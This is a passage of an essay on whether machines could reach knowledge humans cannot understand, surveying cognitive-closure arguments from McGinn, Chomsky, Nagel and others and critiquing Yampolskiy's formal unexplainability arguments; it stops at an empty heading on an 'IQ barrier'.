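# Whether machines could produce knowledge that human minds cannot reach

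## What it would mean for knowledge to be beyond human reach

Philosophers have long asked whether some truths about the world are closed to people, however hard they try to reach them. A machine that reasoned better than any person might discover things that no person could comprehend, even with the machine's full account of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a work on how researchers study the inner workings of neural networks (programs that learn from data), expresses the fear that people may end up living in a world built on knowledge that nobody understands. But "beyond human reach" has several meanings, and some of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them.

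### A theorem with a billion steps

Suppose a machine produces a short, true statement about whole numbers, with a proof a billion steps long. Each step applies a fixed rule of logic to earlier lines, and a first-year student could follow any one of them. A number theorist who read one step a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to finish. So she runs a second program that only compares each step with the rules, and it accepts the proof. What knowledge, if any, does this give her?

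On the usual account, she knows that the theorem is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief: a person knows something if it is true and they believe it on good grounds. The number theorist's grounds are her trust in a checking program, rather than any of the reasoning in the proof. But people know a great deal on similar grounds. For example, a traveller can know when the next train arrives because a station clerk told her.

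She does not understand why the theorem is true. Understanding means grasping why something is the case well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one he has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why. One answer, at least as old as Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause. Theorems have no causes in the ordinary sense, so in mathematics the gain must be something else.

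Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, has a small example of it. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noted that 5 is 2² + 1², that 13 is 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares: 8² + 1², or 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the formula by multiplying out both sides, but it seems to come from nowhere. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi gives its "norm", a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. A calculation stays valid if every i is replaced by −i, which implies that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a sum of two squares. Both proofs establish this fact,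 but Avigad finds that the algebra leaves it mysterious, while the Gaussian integers give a sense of understanding it. He argues that this kind of understanding consists of abilities, including the ability to discover the proof and others like it.

Checking a proof is also different from understanding it, and mathematicians often verify a proof line by line and feel that they have not understood it. Avigad cites Henri Poincaré, who observed that most mathematicians also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Even after her 32 years of reading, the number theorist would have checked the proof without understanding it. But she can immediately cite the theorem in her own proofs or write software that depends on it, because using it requires only that the statement be true and that she can read it.

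Feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. If the machine printed an easy-to-read summary along with the proof, the number theorist might feel enlightened and still be unable to do anything new.

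### Explanations, concepts and relaying

An explanation answers a "why" question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression: a good explanation replaces a long list of observations with something short, as an equation and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's movements. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is compressed but isn't an explanation. The theorem with the billion-step proof may have a short explanation that nobody has found. Or the proof may be about as short as any account of the theorem can be, in which case it is less clear that people are missing any understanding.

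*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. A person without the concept of a prime number cannot think that 7 is prime. Philosophers dispute whether concepts are items in the mind, abilities, or abstract objects like the meanings of words, but cognitive scientists mostly assume that they are items in the mind. A representation is anything that stands for part of the world, such as a sentence, a diagram, an equation or a thought. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) describes representing something as translating its properties into an intelligible medium. On this account, a true representation would have been false if the thing it represents had been different.

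Producing knowledge is a different achievement from relaying it to someone else. A station clerk can relay a train's arrival time in a sentence. A teacher who understands how type 2 diabetes works can't pass on that understanding so easily, and her students may repeat everything she says without seeing how it fits together. Philosophers disagree about why. Linda Zagzebski holds that each person has to grasp the subject first hand. Alison Hills treats understanding as a skill, and people rarely acquire skills by being told about them. But some cases count against both views, because understanding seems to pass from one person to another at once. When a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", everyone understands the delay. They already know how traffic affects a journey, and several philosophers think this kind of background knowledge is all that relaying an explanation requires.

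The machine in the example has conveyed that the theorem is true without giving any reason that a person can understand. Its explanation may be bad, or the number theorist may lack some mathematics that she could learn. Anyone who infers a limit of the human mind from a failed explanation has to rule out these more ordinary causes first.

### Four ways of being out of reach

Some knowledge is out of reach only in the sense that people would not have discovered it. Most readers who enjoy the Gaussian-integer proof would never have thought of it, but they can follow it within a few lines. Machines might similarly discover things that no human would have. People would then depend on machines for those discoveries but could still understand them.

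A billion-step proof is out of reach because it is too long for anyone to take in as a whole. People can check it in parts, or have a program check all of it. Avigad mentions real examples, terabyte-sized proofs produced by programs that settle large logical puzzles. Such a proof need not contain anything unfamiliar, and a reader could open it anywhere and follow the line in front of her.

People can also use what they cannot explain. A neural network might forecast frost a month ahead, far better than any meteorologist, though no one can work out how. Farmers would be wise to act on its forecasts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to those of an oracle. The person who receives one has no reasons to believe it that concern the subject matter, here the weather, and has to rely on outside evidence such as the oracle's record. The frosts may still have an ordinary explanation that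 meteorologists have missed.

Finally, there may be things that people cannot represent at all. The usual comparison is with animals. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) concede to the pessimists that a dog will never understand prime numbers. Neither training nor a longer life would change that. A human example is hard to give, because anyone who described it fully would have represented it. The most one can do is point to a question and claim that its answer is beyond us, as the philosopher Colin McGinn does with the question of how brains give rise to consciousness.

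Only this last case is a strict cognitive ceiling, a limit on what human minds can comprehend, however long they try and however well they are taught. Vlerick and Boudry give three conditions for such a ceiling. First, the limit must come from the knower. Our ignorance of what lies past the edge of the visible universe does not count, because no creature could observe it from where we are. Second, the limit must hold in principle, and not because time, money or interest ran out. Third, it must be complete, so that people could not arrive at a true theory at all. The long proof does not qualify, because a reader can understand every line and could get through it given enough years. The frost forecasts do not qualify either, as long as somebody might still work out an explanation.

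Whether knowledge is beyond human reach can depend on whether "reach" means in principle or in practice. A proof that would take a million years to read is accessible in principle but useless in practice. Someone worried about dependence on machines may reasonably care more about what people can reach in practice.

### Accurate theories that nobody can picture

People can represent something accurately without grasping it intuitively. Boudry and colleagues distinguish representational access, the ability to form an accurate description or model of something, from imaginative understanding, the immediate, intuitive comprehension of that description or model. Their example is the tesseract, a four-dimensional cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, and can calculate its projections in three dimensions, but probably none of them can visualize one as they can a cube.

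Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles, is the standard example of access without intuitive comprehension. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understands it. The standard theory describes a physical state with "probability amplitudes", which are complex numbers and so, like the Gaussian integers, have an ordinary part and a multiple of i. The squared size of an amplitude gives the probability of a measurement result. Unlike ordinary probabilities, amplitudes can cancel each other out, which produces interference. Physicists can instead use the Wigner function, which looks more like an ordinary spread of probabilities except that some of its values are negative. Both formulations give the same predictions, and physicists do not try to agree on which is the true picture.

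Feynman's remark is fair as a claim about imaginative understanding, but it goes too far as a claim about understanding in general. Experienced physicists apply the theory to new problems and often sense that an answer is wrong before they have done the calculation, which is a large part of grasping why something is so. Boudry and colleagues add that this kind of intuition comes in degrees and grows with practice, though the mathematics remains indispensable. Bafflement is therefore weak evidence that the truth is inaccessible. Clarity is also weak evidence that one has found the truth, since a student can clearly grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and, as Vlerick and Boudry point out, she then comprehends a false theory.

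### What humans can represent and what a machine can

The problem can be drawn as two overlapping circles, H for everything that humans can represent and M for everything that some machine can represent. Whole numbers, for example, are in both. What, if anything, is in M but not in H?

Whether knowledge is beyond human reach depends on how one draws H. The circle covers everything people could come to represent, including concepts they have not yet learned, so the concepts they have now fill only part of it. Diophantus had no complex numbers and could not have stated the Gaussian-integer proof. A student today, with the same kind of brain, can learn the proof in an afternoon, so complex numbers were in H all along. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in a passage quoted by Margolis and Laurence, allows for concepts that humans never acquire because of their intellectual limitations, and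 others they never acquire because the expanding sun wipes them out too soon. Concepts that people miss only for lack of time belong in H, even if nobody ever learns them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar diagram, but their human circle is smaller because it holds only the concepts that people understand without special help. People could learn many of the machine concepts outside it through effort, translation or good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that matter to a machine's computation and that people could not grasp even with all that help. In the diagram with the larger human circle, these are the concepts outside H. A machine whose concepts look strange today may have no alien concepts.

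If people cannot grasp a concept that a machine uses, they are not necessarily missing knowledge. The machine might sort its data by a feature that corresponds to nothing of interest in the world, in which case they would miss only truths about the machine.

Tools make the boundary of H harder to place. No scientist could model the earth's climate in her head, as Boudry and colleagues observe, but scientists do model it with mathematics, computers and the help of other scientists. It would be odd to exclude such aids, but if every tool counts, so does the machine itself, and H includes M by definition. A sensible rule is to count a tool only when the person using it ends up with the representation herself. By this rule, the number theorist's checking program does not count, because she learns whether the proof is valid but its billion steps stay in the machine.

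The main positions differ on the part of M that lies outside H. The philosophers of mind McGinn and Jerry Fodor hold that the fixed structure of the human mind puts some truths permanently beyond it. Others use formal arguments from mathematics and the theory of computation to argue that a machine could go further than people can follow. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Boudry and colleagues argue more cautiously that nobody can say in advance what the limits would be for minds extended by tools and other minds. According to the limits argument, a machine could never relay to people anything that lies outside H.

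## The case for a ceiling on human minds

The idea that some truths are beyond the human mind because of its makeup is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century John Locke thought people could never have a true science of matter, and David Hume later wrote that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to permanent obscurity. The modern case comes mainly from Fodor, McGinn, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It is often called "mysterianism", from a label the philosopher Owen Flanagan coined for pessimism about explaining consciousness. Its defenders make no appeal to the supernatural, and most ask why humans, who are animals, should be able to understand everything when no other animal can.

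### Why a mind with a structure might have limits

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor called human minds "epistemically bounded" because any mind must have some built-in structure, which restricts the concepts it can acquire. So there must be, in his words, "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry's essay for The Conversation). One objection is that people can acquire concepts by deferring to experts. Someone who knows almost no physics can still think about quarks, because she uses the word to mean whatever physicists mean by it. She could think about a property that only a machine had identified in the same way. But deferring would not make her understand either, so Fodor's limit could still apply to understanding.

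Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that a ceiling follows from ordinary biology. The genes that allow a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. An organism whose genes imposed no constraints would be shapeless, moulded by chance features of its surroundings. Chomsky expects that whatever equips people to understand some things must likewise leave them unequipped to understand others. He therefore divides questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, if at all.

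Chomsky argues that human minds may be able to produce infinitely many ideas and still be unable to reach some. Replying to Deutsch, who holds that progress can continue without bound, he points out that English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. He is right that an infinite range can still leave things out, but his example also suggests a reply, since English speakers can describe more or less anything that Greek speakers can. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) argues more generally that biology may rule out some ways of representing the world without making any part of it impossible to represent, because people may be able to represent the same thing in another way.

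Chomsky uses gravity as a test case. Galileo and Descartes thought of the world as a machine whose parts move one another by contact, and they counted a theory as intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build what it described. Newton's gravity acts across empty space. Newton himself thought this absurd, but he never found an alternative. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly lowered their goal from finding the world itself conceivable to finding theories that they could understand.

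The demand for contact seems to be present almost from birth. Vlerick describes experiments in which the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon showed infants of three to eight months possible and impossible events and measured how long they looked at each. Infants look longer at what surprises them, and they already expect objects to move one another only by touching. Newton's theory violated that expectation, but physicists still stated the law, tested it and used it to predict the movements of the planets. They had representational access to gravity without imaginative understanding of it. This history supports Chomsky's claim that human minds come with a particular structure, but it counts against the idea that such a structure stops people from finding true theories.

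### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn goes further than Fodor and Chomsky, because he names a truth that he thinks is out of reach and tries to explain why. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind's ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it.

McGinn illustrates this with a "Humean mind", whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. (Hume thought human minds were like this, but McGinn disagrees.) Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and could wonder why. But it could never reach the correct explanation, because it has never perceived a molecule and so could not form the concept of one. Heat and pressure would seem mysterious to it, though there is nothing mysterious about them.

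McGinn thinks that people are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how it produces experience, because otherwise experience would be a miracle. People could look for P by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals things laid out in space, such as cells and their movements, and McGinn challenges readers to imagine one that would make clear why the brain is conscious.

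Scientists also infer things that they cannot observe, as they did with molecules. McGinn replies that such inferences never go far enough beyond the observations, because explaining physical observations requires only physical properties. Consciousness is not among those observations, so he concludes that nothing will lead scientists to the property that explains it.

He adds an argument about bats, which navigate by echolocation, listening for the echoes of their own calls. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that theory, a person would need a concept of the experience, which McGinn holds nobody can form without having experiences of that kind. In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), he extended his argument to other subjects. People make sense of things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the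 parts combine, and, as Vlerick and Boudry report, he argued that consciousness, the self and free will cannot be understood this way.

The argument about inference seems the weakest part of McGinn's case. Perhaps nobody would arrive at P by studying the brain alone, but researchers also ask people what they are experiencing and look for a theory that explains why the reports and the brain activity go together. McGinn gives no separate argument that this combined evidence could never lead to P. He even concedes, in answering a different objection, that people can see intelligible connections between concepts that come from different faculties.

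### Nagel's argument for inconceivable truths

McGinn assumes that reality could contain things that people cannot conceive. Some philosophers deny this, and Nagel argues against them in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* gives a simple version of the claim Nagel rejects: necessarily, if something exists, one of us could conceive that it exists. To count as "one of us", a person must have mental capacities not significantly better or worse than Nagel's own.

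Nagel asks us to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can think and talk about much of the world, but they will never understand Gödel's theorem, a famous result in mathematical logic. The theorem would still be true if nobody else had ever existed, so one of these people would be wrong to claim that nothing could exist beyond what people like her could conceive. Adults of ordinary intelligence have no better reason to make that claim about themselves, since there could be beings whose understanding exceeds theirs just as theirs exceeds that of the people Nagel imagines.

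This is a strong argument that some truths could be inconceivable to us, but it does not show that any are, or give us a way to tell what they might be about. Nagel aimed it partly at the philosopher Donald Davidson, whom he regarded as an idealist, someone who makes what exists depend on what minds can conceive. If Nagel is right, whether there is a ceiling is a question about human minds in particular, which the arguments from evolution and from animals are meant to answer.

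### The evolutionary argument

The first of these arguments runs as follows.

1. The human brain is a product of natural selection.
2. Natural selection favours abilities that help an animal survive and reproduce, and our ancestors did not need to understand consciousness or the structure of the universe to do either.
3. So nothing about the brain's origins ensures that it can understand every truth.
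4. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain with these origins could understand every truth anyway.
5. So there are probably truths that it cannot understand.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is sympathetic to this reasoning, though critics often accuse him of claiming too much for science. According to Boudry, Pinker asks why natural selection would have given our ancestors the brainpower to understand the wider cosmos when they could spread their genes without it.

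Boudry answers that brains did not evolve to discover their own origins either, but people discovered them. Evolution also did not prepare anyone for the idea that the earth moves, or that living things too small to see can kill. The philosopher Robert McCauley, whom Boudry quotes, observes that these ideas were once as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics is now. So people can understand things their ancestors did not need to understand. It does not follow that they can understand everything, and a defender of the ceiling can say that evolution, the moving earth and germs all lie below it.

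Steps 1 to 3 seem right, so the argument depends on step 4. How remarkable the coincidence would be depends on how the mind works. Fodor thought that much of the mind consists of specialized systems, each suited to a particular kind of task. If all human understanding came from such systems, it would be surprising for them to cover every subject. But if people also have some general ability to form and test ideas, a single fortunate accident might be enough to cover them all. Vlerick notes that researchers still dispute how far the mind divides into specialized parts.

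The pessimists differ in how much they rely on evolution. Vlerick reads Fodor and Chomsky as deriving closure from the fact that the mind is an evolved organ. McGinn thinks evolution makes closure very likely, but he also offers separate arguments, such as one about consciousness. In 1989 he claimed only that nothing guarantees success, and he asked readers to consider how absurd it would be to say that Cro-Magnon man could know everything.

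This example works against his argument. The Cro-Magnons were early modern humans who lived in Europe about 40,000 years ago, and Boudry points out that people have not changed biologically since then. He imagines extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting around that time to assess the species' mental potential. They would have found no writing, mathematics or science, and might well have concluded that these creatures could never conceive of curved space-time. But the descendants of those hunter-gatherers worked out general relativity with the same kind of brain.

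### The argument from animals

The other argument is an analogy.

1. Rats cannot learn to run a prime-number maze, in which the correct turns come at, say, the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, however much training they get.
2. They fail because of how rat minds work, which leaves them without the concept of a prime number.
3. Human minds are also biological products with a particular structure.
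4. So there may well be things that human minds cannot grasp because of how they work.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares this argument to one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought there might be life on other planets because, like the earth, they are lit by the sun and some have moons. Such an argument aims only to show that its conclusion deserves to be taken seriously, but even that requires relevant similarities. If one book is worth reading, that is no reason to read another with a cover of the same colour. A shared biological origin looks more relevant than the colour of a cover, unless people have something rats lack that makes the difference.

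The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think that our ability to understand a question counts against the claim that its answer is beyond us. Dennett points out that a dog cannot even understand the question whether there is a largest prime number. But people can ask how brains produce consciousness, discuss the question and improve it. The problems that mysterians think humans cannot solve are therefore quite unlike those that animals cannot solve, because people already understand the questions. Kriegel makes the stronger claim, in a passage that Demircioglu quotes, that understanding a question necessarily goes with understanding its possible answers, so anyone who can formulate a problem can also formulate its solution.

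Dennett supports the objection with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its volumes must be the best account of consciousness in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett suggests that people who can understand all the sentences could understand the book.

One problem with Dennett's example is that a reader can follow every line of a text without understanding the whole, as the number theorist might with her long proof. More basically, the library must contain the best English book on consciousness, but that book might still be bad. The example works only if the solution can be put into our language, and McGinn claims that people cannot build the concept they need out of the concepts they have. If he is right, no arrangement of English words would convey that concept to them, and even the best book would fail to explain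 consciousness.

Kriegel's principle also seems too strong. Nagel's nine-year-olds could ask why the sky is dark at night. They would know roughly what an answer looks like, since it begins with "because", but the correct one might be beyond them. McGinn's Humean mind is in the same position when it wonders about the gas. According to Demircioglu, Kriegel himself allows that some problems may have solutions that evade us, so it is hard to read him as ruling out closure altogether.

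Demircioglu's own reply distinguishes two kinds of closure. An animal's closure to a property is linguistic if the animal would need to understand questions about the property in order to grasp it, and non-linguistic if understanding questions is irrelevant to grasping it. Dennett and Kriegel's objection applies to linguistic closure, where the animal's failure could be explained by its lack of language, which people have. In non-linguistic cases, lack of language does not explain the failure, so having language does not set people apart from animals. Demircioglu concludes that the analogy still holds for these cases.

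Dennett accepts that a chimpanzee may easily grasp something that a dog cannot. Neither animal can pose questions in a language, so some other difference between their minds must explain why only the chimpanzee succeeds. If minds without language can differ in this way, perhaps human minds have similar limits.

Even so, Dennett and Kriegel could say that language might let people understand things that a dog never could, whatever the reason for the dog's failure. The reply therefore needs an example of something that a language user could ask about but never grasp. The usual example is what it is like to be a bat. People understand the question, and many philosophers think that no description could give them the answer, though Dennett disagrees. The dispute therefore depends on whether some things cannot be grasped through words, which the comparison with animals cannot settle.

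Demircioglu also grants that people can ask about any property. To ask about space-time, for example, someone need only say "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space-time'?" But if asking is this easy, being able to ask a question is poor evidence that one could understand the answer. I think the analogy still gives a reason to take human closure seriously, as Demircioglu intended. It does not make closure probable or identify anything to which people are closed.

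### What another kind of mind might grasp

If there is a ceiling, it need not apply to machines. McGinn distinguishes absolute closure, where no possible mind could solve a problem, from relative closure, where some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not. He thinks most closure is relative, as with elementary arithmetic, which people can do and armadillos cannot. Chomsky allows that a "differently structured intelligence" might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people cannot solve them. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that computers may come to grasp what human brains cannot, though Deutsch denies that anything is beyond human understanding in this way.

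McGinn's view also implies that more intelligence might not help. Fodor, reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books, summarized the position as saying that either we are not smart enough for the mind-body problem or we are "smart in the wrong way", and added that these may come to the same thing. For McGinn they are different. He writes that our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still fail, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. Solving the problem would require a mind that formed its concepts in some other way. His nearest comparison is mathematics, since our concepts of numbers do not seem to come from perceiving anything. A mind that could think about brains and experiences as we think about numbers might solve the problem easily.

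So if McGinn is right, a machine that was merely faster than people, or had a better memory, would be no closer to understanding consciousness. A machine that learned from photographs, recordings and human writing might not be either, because its material would come from human perception and introspection. It could still form concepts quite differently from us, and McGinn's argument gives no way to tell in advance. He leaves open whether the mind-body problem is beyond every possible mind, in which case no machine could solve it.

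McGinn also suspects that the correct theory of consciousness is fairly simple. Consciousness appeared early in the history of animals, well before language, and he infers that it probably takes less biological engineering than language does. A machine's account of consciousness might therefore fit on a page. People could read it in a minute, unlike the billion-step proof, but they would lack the concept they needed to understand it.

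### Being closed and being stuck

It is unclear what evidence could show that people cannot solve a problem, rather than that they have not solved it yet. McGinn admits that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also says that Locke's pessimism about matter now looks mistaken, which is a reason to be cautious about similar claims.

Chomsky gives another example of how misleading failure can be. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that nobody could yet reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Some eminent scientists had concluded that chemistry was only a way of calculating the results of experiments. No one could have carried out the reduction with the physics of the time. Quantum theory then changed physics, and scientists were able to unify it with a chemistry that had hardly changed. Chemists and physicists had been stuck because they lacked concepts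 that they later acquired, but at the time this might have felt to them just like closure.

McGinn relies partly on how deeply consciousness baffles people, but bafflement does not distinguish the cases either. Boudry complains that McGinn sometimes writes as if people will never find the true theory of consciousness, and sometimes as if they might find it but be unable to make sense of it. Only never finding it would be a strict ceiling. In a later post, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn says that explanatory closure "just means the difficulty of explaining things", and he calls the suggested explanations of closure "not very impressive". If closure is just difficulty, people are closed to many things, but it does not follow that they will stay that way.

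Better evidence would come from a theory of the human mind. If scientists knew how people form concepts, they might be able to show that people could never form a certain concept. Chomsky recommends research of this kind, and sees no contradiction in people studying the limits of their own understanding. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* mentions a practical benefit, that people could set aside the problems that turned out to be out of reach. McGinn's 1989 paper attempts such an argument, but it relies on a rough sketch of how people form concepts. His list of mysteries has also changed, which makes it hard to have much confidence in where he draws the boundary. In 1989 he thought that no unknowable property would solve the problem of free will, because the concept was incoherent. Four years later he counted free will among the problems that our minds are not built to solve.

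Boudry thinks that anyone who declares a particular problem closed to human minds must know the nature of the problem, the structure of the human mind and why the two can never fit. They must also show that no combination of tools and collaborators would help. Dennett adds that people who frame a question precisely enough to call it unanswerable have already begun to investigate it. These are good objections to McGinn's claim about consciousness, but they have less force against the general claim that some truths are beyond us. Boudry calls it arrogant to presume this, because nothing can be said about questions that nobody can frame. But a person can have some reason to think there is a limit without being able to say what lies beyond it.

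People can be fairly sure that rats cannot understand prime numbers, because people understand them and have watched the training fail. Nobody has been able to study people in this way, but a sufficiently capable machine might. If it had a theory of consciousness whose predictions kept coming true, and generations of able, patiently taught students never understood it, that would be much better evidence of a ceiling than philosophers have had so far. It would not be conclusive, though. The extraterrestrial visitors would almost certainly have failed to teach general relativity to the adults they met 40,000 years ago, yet humans later came to understand it.

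## Formal arguments that a machine could exceed human comprehension

The arguments from evolution and from animals could at most make it plausible that there is a limit to what human minds can understand. Some computer scientists have tried to make a stronger case using impossibility results from mathematics. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. Most of the mathematics in these arguments is correct, but we still need to check whether it implies that a machine could know something people could not understand.

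### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy gives the example of a bank that uses a neural network to decide who gets a mortgage, based on 100 facts about each applicant. A complete explanation of a refusal would list all 100 facts along with the network's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. No applicant would learn much from it. The bank could instead name the one or two facts that mattered most, but the others also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them.

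He generalizes the example as follows.

1. A useful explanation of a decision must be shorter than the complete model and data that produced it.
2. An accurate explanation must keep all the information relevant to the decision, so it is a form of lossless compression, like a zip file from which one can recover the original exactly.
3. Some data have no shorter description that keeps all the information.
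4. So some decisions have no explanation that is both useful and accurate.

Step 3 is a theorem that can be proved by counting. A computer stores data as strings of bits, each 0 or 1. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones: four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string. Each shorter string can describe only one three-bit string, so at least one three-bit string has no shorter description.

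The same count shows that saving more than a few bits is rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A description at least k bits shorter has at most n − k bits, and the number of strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

Dividing by 2ⁿ shows that fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹ strings have a description at least k bits shorter. For k = 20, this is fewer than 1 in 524,288, however long the strings are. So if someone picked a million-bit file at random, a zip program would almost certainly fail to shorten it by even 20 bits. Zip programs are useful only because the files people keep are very unusual, with a lot of repetition and pattern.

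The data behind a machine's decisions may be just as unusual. A network that makes good decisions about applicants it has never encountered must rely on regularities, and data with regularities usually have a shorter description. The count covers all possible strings, so it does not establish whether the data behind a particular decision have one.

The standard for explanation in step 2 is also too high. Physicists explain why a hot gas presses harder on its container by saying that its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder. The explanation is better for leaving out the position of each molecule. Similarly, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her probably wants to know what would have changed the decision. It might be exactly true that the network would have approved her if she had earned £5,000 more, and the bank could check this by running the network again with the higher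 income. That explanation would be accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything in the model.

But if a decision did depend on every detail of data with no shorter description, it would have no short explanation for any mind, because the counting argument applies to a machine's descriptions as much as to ours. For example, someone who has read a record of a thousand coin tosses knows which ones came up heads, and there is no further pattern for a more intelligent reader to see. Yampolskiy accepts something close to this. He writes that the problem remains when another AI asks for the explanation, and that a system may not understand how it reaches its own decisions. If so, people who insist on explanations may sometimes have to accept worse decisions, as he warns, but they are not missing an understanding that the machine has.

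The length of a description depends on the language, so a string might have a short description in a machine's internal code and only a very long one in ours. But anyone with a program for translating the code could put it in front of the machine's description, and the two together would be a description in our language. The translator adds the same number of bits for every string. If it had to contain most of what the machine had learned, it might run to billions of bits, and people would face the same problem as with the billion-step proof.

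Hidden knowledge seems more likely where a short description exists but is hard to find. The first million digits of π look random, yet a short program can print them. Someone who had never heard of π might study the digits for a lifetime without noticing a pattern. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, whom Yampolskiy cites, distinguish how far a string can be compressed from how hard it is to learn a good explanation of it. A machine might be much better than people at finding such explanations. But a short description is easy to pass on, and the count gives no reason to think people would fail to understand it.

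### Minds with more states

Yampolskiy has a second counting argument, which he takes from his earlier work on the range of possible minds.

1. A human mind has a finite number of possible states.
2. There is no upper limit on how many states a mind could have, so some possible minds have far more.
3. To understand a mind fully, one needs a separate state of one's own for each of its states.
4. So there are possible minds that no human can fully understand.

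He appeals to the pigeonhole principle, the fact that if ten pigeons occupy nine holes, at least two must share a hole. A person with fewer states than a machine would have to use one state for two of the machine's states, and so could not tell them apart.

This would matter if understanding something required a copy of it. A 16-gigabyte memory stick stores 128 billion bits. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if we crudely treat each neuron as either on or off, the memory stick has more possible states than the brain. A real brain has many more states, but a large enough memory would exceed any finite number. Engineers still understand memory sticks, because they consist of billions of copies of a few parts, and engineers can work out what any part will do.

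A defender could reply that a mind is not so repetitive. That may be true, but then the difficulty comes from how the mind works, which counting its states does not reveal. Step 3 would also make it nearly impossible to understand another person fully. If two people had the same number of states, each would need all of their own to mirror the other, with none left for thinking about anything else.

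The conclusion is also about understanding the machine itself, while this report's question is whether people could understand what it discovers. A machine with an enormous number of states could still prove a theorem in half a page.

### Weaker and stronger automata

Computer scientists have proved that some kinds of machine can do things that simpler kinds cannot. The proofs concern automata, idealized machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The simplest kind, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of states and reads the string once from left to right.

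Suppose a finite automaton has to accept only strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. An automaton with 100 states cannot do this. While reading the first 101 a's, it must be in the same state at two points, say after 40 a's and after 73. It will therefore give the same answer for 40 a's followed by 40 b's and for 73 a's followed by 40 b's, which is wrong for one of them. The same argument applies to any finite number of states.

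A pushdown automaton also has a stack, a pile of markers that it adds to and removes from only at the top. It can add a marker for every a, remove one for every b, and check that the pile runs out exactly at the end. But it cannot recognize strings of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, which a more powerful automaton can. Turing machines are at the top of this hierarchy. They have an unlimited tape to write on and are the standard mathematical model of a computer.

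Yampolskiy suggests that people differ from superintelligent machines as weaker automata differ from stronger ones. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to us to have infinite memory. He concedes that no real machine would have infinite memory, and that people with infinite time would belong in the same class as the machine.

That concession greatly weakens the argument. The theorems about pushdown automata and Turing machines depend on unlimited memory. Every physical machine has finite memory and so is strictly a finite automaton, as is a person. The difference in size between them may matter in practice, but the theorems do not show that it is a difference in kind.

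People can also extend their memories with paper, and Turing based his machine on a person doing sums on squared paper. Deutsch relies on this kind of universality when he argues that people can understand anything explicable. Recognizing strings is also different from understanding them. A child can grasp the rule for aaabbb in a minute but would soon lose count in a string of a million letters, while a pushdown automaton would keep count without understanding anything.

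### An IQ barrier

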